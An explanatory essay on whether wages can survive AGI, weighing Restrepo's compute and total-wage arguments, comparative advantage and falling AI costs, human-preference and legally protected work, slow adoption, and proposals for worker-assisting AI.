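Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far away this is. The world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, according to a 2023 estimate, and a human brain may perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would have had 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of all the computers. If the computers' total doubled every year, it would match the brains' total in 16 to 23 years. It could happen much sooner, because a machine may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

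Restrepo also proves that workers' total wages can't be lower with AGI than before it. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced what they used to produce. If they had been earning less than the value of that output in the AGI economy, the move would increase total output. But in an efficient market economy, rearranging workers can't increase output, so wages with AGI must be at least as high as before.

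The proof offers limited reassurance because it covers total wages, so some workers can lose a great deal while others gain. It also compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power. In the invented economy with 90 machines, the wage is 1.00 both when machines can do nothing and when they can do everything, but it reaches 4.31 in between. Today's workers already benefit from machines, so their wages could fall a long way without contradicting Restrepo's proof.

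The proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need land and energy, and data centres would compete with them for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and land, and that even if it did not, wages and the income from these resources combined would still rise. That would benefit landowners, but a tenant could end up with a lower wage and a higher rent.

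The path of wages over the transition could depend heavily on what limits automation. If computing power is the main limit, firms automate gradually and workers have time to change tasks. If computing power is plentiful but firms don't yet know how to automate each task, every breakthrough can remove many people's work at once. Workers whose skill is the last obstacle may earn a large premium until a breakthrough automates that skill, so high pay in an occupation is weak evidence that it is safe from AI.

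### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

Some economists reply that people can keep well-paid work even if machines are better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that comparative advantage makes this possible. Many readers thought this was a guarantee, and the post was republished in 2026 with a clarification.

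The reply depends on computing power being scarce. According to Econlib, AI is limited by computing power, as people are by time. Suppose a computer earns $60 an hour designing drugs. It could also prepare a set of accounts in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour. Using the computer for the accounts would lose its owner $30 worth of drug design, so the owner does better to pay an accountant $25, even though the computer is twice as fast.

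The accountant has a job here without improving the accounts. What the accountant contributes is half an hour of the computer's time, and nobody will pay more than $30 for that. In general:

highest wage = price of an hour of computing × hours of computing needed to replace an hour of human work

In the example, this is $60 × 0.5 = $30. A firm may pay more for a while out of habit or because of a contract, but its competitors can then undercut it.

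In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds that the price per token (a small piece of text) from models of a given capability falls much more slowly, by about 40% a year. The table shows how the accountant's $30 ceiling would change if the cost of doing the accounts fell at either rate.

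| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $2.31 | $0.18 | $0.01 |
| 40% | $18.00 | $10.80 | $6.48 |

Neither rate applies directly to accounting. Roodman and Bye measured performance in mathematics, science and games, and they call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Zhu's figure is uncertain, ranging from about 10% to 59% a year. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell at constant quality, but the data covered too few models to test Epoch's estimate.

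The fall also slows over time. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a given level of performance drops at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If jobs follow the same pattern, the ceiling would fall fastest just after AI learns to do them, when workers have had the least time to prepare.

Smith answers that cheaper AI doesn't have to lower its opportunity cost, the value of whatever else it could be doing. In a reply to a reader on Noahpinion, he calls this the only cost that matters for comparative advantage. Suppose the computer becomes 13 times faster at both drug design and accounts. An hour of drug design now earns $780 and the accounts take a little over two minutes. Giving up that time still costs $30, so the most the accountant can charge for the job hasn't changed.

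But that requires the price of drug designs to stay the same when every computer produces 13 times as many. If the price falls 13-fold, the computer earns $60 an hour again and the accounts cost $2.31. Building more computers also lowers the ceiling. Comparative advantage can therefore protect wages only if valuable new uses for computing appear as fast as computing power grows.

The prices that AI companies charge are evidence about the opportunity cost of AI work, because they reflect the competing uses of computing time. A company that could earn $30 from its computers elsewhere has little reason to sell the same computing time for $2.31, unless it is subsidising customers to gain market share. If the market price of a piece of work falls, its opportunity cost has probably fallen too.

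Restrepo adds that comparative advantage doesn't require people and AI to specialise in different work. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one produces both goods, and its costs set their relative price. If there is enough computing power, AI will both design drugs and do accounts, and human accountants will have to match its price.

Freethink's *No, AI won’t take all the jobs. Here’s why*, an essay by the founder of an AI start-up, argues that AI workers will be far more expensive than today's subscriptions suggest. It estimates that one running around the clock will cost between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, but that is only about $7 to $27 an hour. If such a system did as much in an hour as a professional, it would be cheaper than many professionals even at those prices.

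The essay is more convincing on the cost of checking AI's work. Suppose the AI prepares the accounts for $2.31, and an accountant who earns $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking them. The total is $12.31, of which the accountant gets $10. If the AI then becomes another 13 times cheaper, the total falls only to $10.18. The accountant's $40 wage is above the ceiling for preparing accounts because checking them is a different task, and the firm believes AI can't check its own work.

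The firm still needs only a quarter of the accountant's time for each set of accounts. It has reason to pay for the check only if the accountant corrects more mistakes than they introduce, or if the mistakes they correct are much more serious than the new ones.

### Work that is still too hard for AI

AI that does only cognitive work would leave physical work to people. Korinek and Suh note that walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but takes machines a lot of computing. They think this only delays automation, and that advances in robotics could soon allow machines to do much of the physical work.

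Even while AI can't do physical work, there may be too little of it for the office workers AI replaces. Suppose 60 of a country's 100 workers have office jobs and 40 do physical work. If AI replaces half of the office workers and they all move to physical work, the number of people doing it rises from 40 to 70. Wages for that work will fall unless demand for it grows a great deal. It might, because ageing populations need more care and cheaper design could lead to more building. Even so, the switch would be hard for some office workers, such as a 55-year-old lawyer retraining as a roofer.

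In these jobs, people would complement AI in the economists' sense. A free building design is worth more when someone can build it, and the builder contributes something the AI can't, even without improving the design.

People may also still have something to add in open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If this gap persists, people could improve the work by choosing which questions to pursue and noticing when an answer misses the point.

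It is much less clear how long the gap will last. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. Developers can also turn some open-ended tasks into verifiable ones, for example by training models on experts' ratings of research papers.

The Freethink essay also argues that an AI can't help people who are unable to say what they want. This is true, but a human consultant has the same problem and deals with it by asking questions, which an AI can do too. The client still has to supply the preferences, so people have a lasting role as clients, but clients usually pay for the work rather than earn money from it.

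### Customers who want a person

If people prefer a human therapist because the therapist is warmer or more perceptive than a machine, a better machine could satisfy that preference. Restrepo imagines an AI system that can do everything the best therapists can, with perfect knowledge of the patient and without tiring, and doubts that many people would still insist on a human. Parents with a sick child would probably choose the better diagnosis over care from a human.

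Other customers want a person for the person's own sake. Chess fans still watch grandmasters, although engines play far better. A machine can't do this job at any price, because the audience is paying partly to watch a human. The cost of computing therefore doesn't limit what such work can pay. This is an exception to Restrepo's assumption that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch.

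A modest preference of this kind could support high wages if AI made the economy much richer. Suppose workers receive 600 of a country's total income of 1,000. AI then raises that income to 10,000 and takes over all work except services that people want other people to provide. If those services make up 10% of spending and all of that money goes to workers, total wages rise to 1,000. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 10%, but workers earn two-thirds more.

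Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion about what they call "nostalgic jobs", which society reserves for people even though machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible.

The main uncertainty is how much people would spend. The Freethink essay cites bank tellers as evidence that customers like having the option of talking to a person, but American banks now employ far fewer tellers than in 2010. Some of the demand would also go to very few people, since millions can watch the same performer. And if robots became hard to tell from people, as Korinek and Suh think possible, customers would need a way to verify that they were dealing with a human.

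### Legal protection and slow change

The law can reserve work for people regardless of what customers want, and judges are the usual example. A defendant may reasonably want someone who can be held responsible for the verdict, in which case a human judge adds accountability that a count of correct verdicts doesn't measure. But a judge who signs whatever the AI recommends may keep the job without improving any decision.

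Such protection could become harder to defend as AI improves. Korinek and Suh suggest that if AI judges were shown to be fairer and to make fewer errors, people might no longer accept leaving decisions to human judges.

Slowing automation to protect wages could also become very expensive. Korinek and Suh simulated a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their baseline AGI scenario, it has no reason to intervene for 14 years. After that, its intervention keeps wages growing when they would otherwise have collapsed. The country gives up little output at first, but eventually gives up almost everything it could have produced. Voters might prefer to allow the automation and share the proceeds, if they trusted the government to share them.

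Even without legal protection, organisations may take a long time to replace people. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They list regulation, professional norms, inertia and political resistance among the obstacles. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were also transformative.

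This is a good reason to doubt that most jobs will disappear within a few years of AI becoming able to do them. Dial telephones took decades to replace most operators. A delay of 15 years would allow a 50-year-old to work until retirement. In Korinek and Suh's model, it also gives investors time to build more machines, which raises the value of the tasks that people still do.

But a delay doesn't make people better than AI at the work, and Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every obstacle. They criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. If reformers take their advice, some jobs that these obstacles protect will go sooner.

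### Can developers build AI that needs experts?

How far AI replaces people may depend partly on what developers choose to build. In a 2022 essay, Erik Brynjolfsson used the term "Turing Trap" for the danger of concentrating on machines that imitate people. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person. Workers whom machines can replace lose the bargaining power they need to insist on a share of the gains. AI that helps people do new things would leave them with more of that power.

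Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson make the same case in their 2026 paper on pro-worker AI. According to Conversable Economist, their examples include tools for teachers, patent examiners and electricians' assistants. They expect AI to be more useful working with people than on its own. But they worry that firms' incentives and habits favour tools that replace workers, and they want governments to encourage tools that assist workers instead.

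One of their targets is the American tax code, which treats spending on machinery more favourably than spending on training. Suppose a firm could raise its profits by the same amount with $100,000 of software or $100,000 of training. If the software brings an extra $10,000 in tax relief, the firm will buy the software. Treating both kinds of spending equally would remove a reason to automate that is unrelated to how well the technology works.

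They also point out that governments have steered technology before. About 10% of American hospitals had electronic health records when a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to encourage their use, and nearly all had them within a decade. This is strong evidence that public money can spread a technology, but weaker evidence that governments can influence what developers invent, because electronic records already existed.

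Better design could certainly improve many human-AI teams, for example by giving people only the cases where the AI is unsure.

It is harder to say whether such tools will keep needing experts. The argument that AI is more useful as a collaborator depends on AI being unreliable alone, and developers are working to make it more reliable. Records of how experts use a tool, including their corrections, are also excellent training data for a system that works without them. If that system does the job as well for less money, a firm that keeps its experts will have to charge more than its competitors, and its customers will have to decide whether the experts are worth the higher price.
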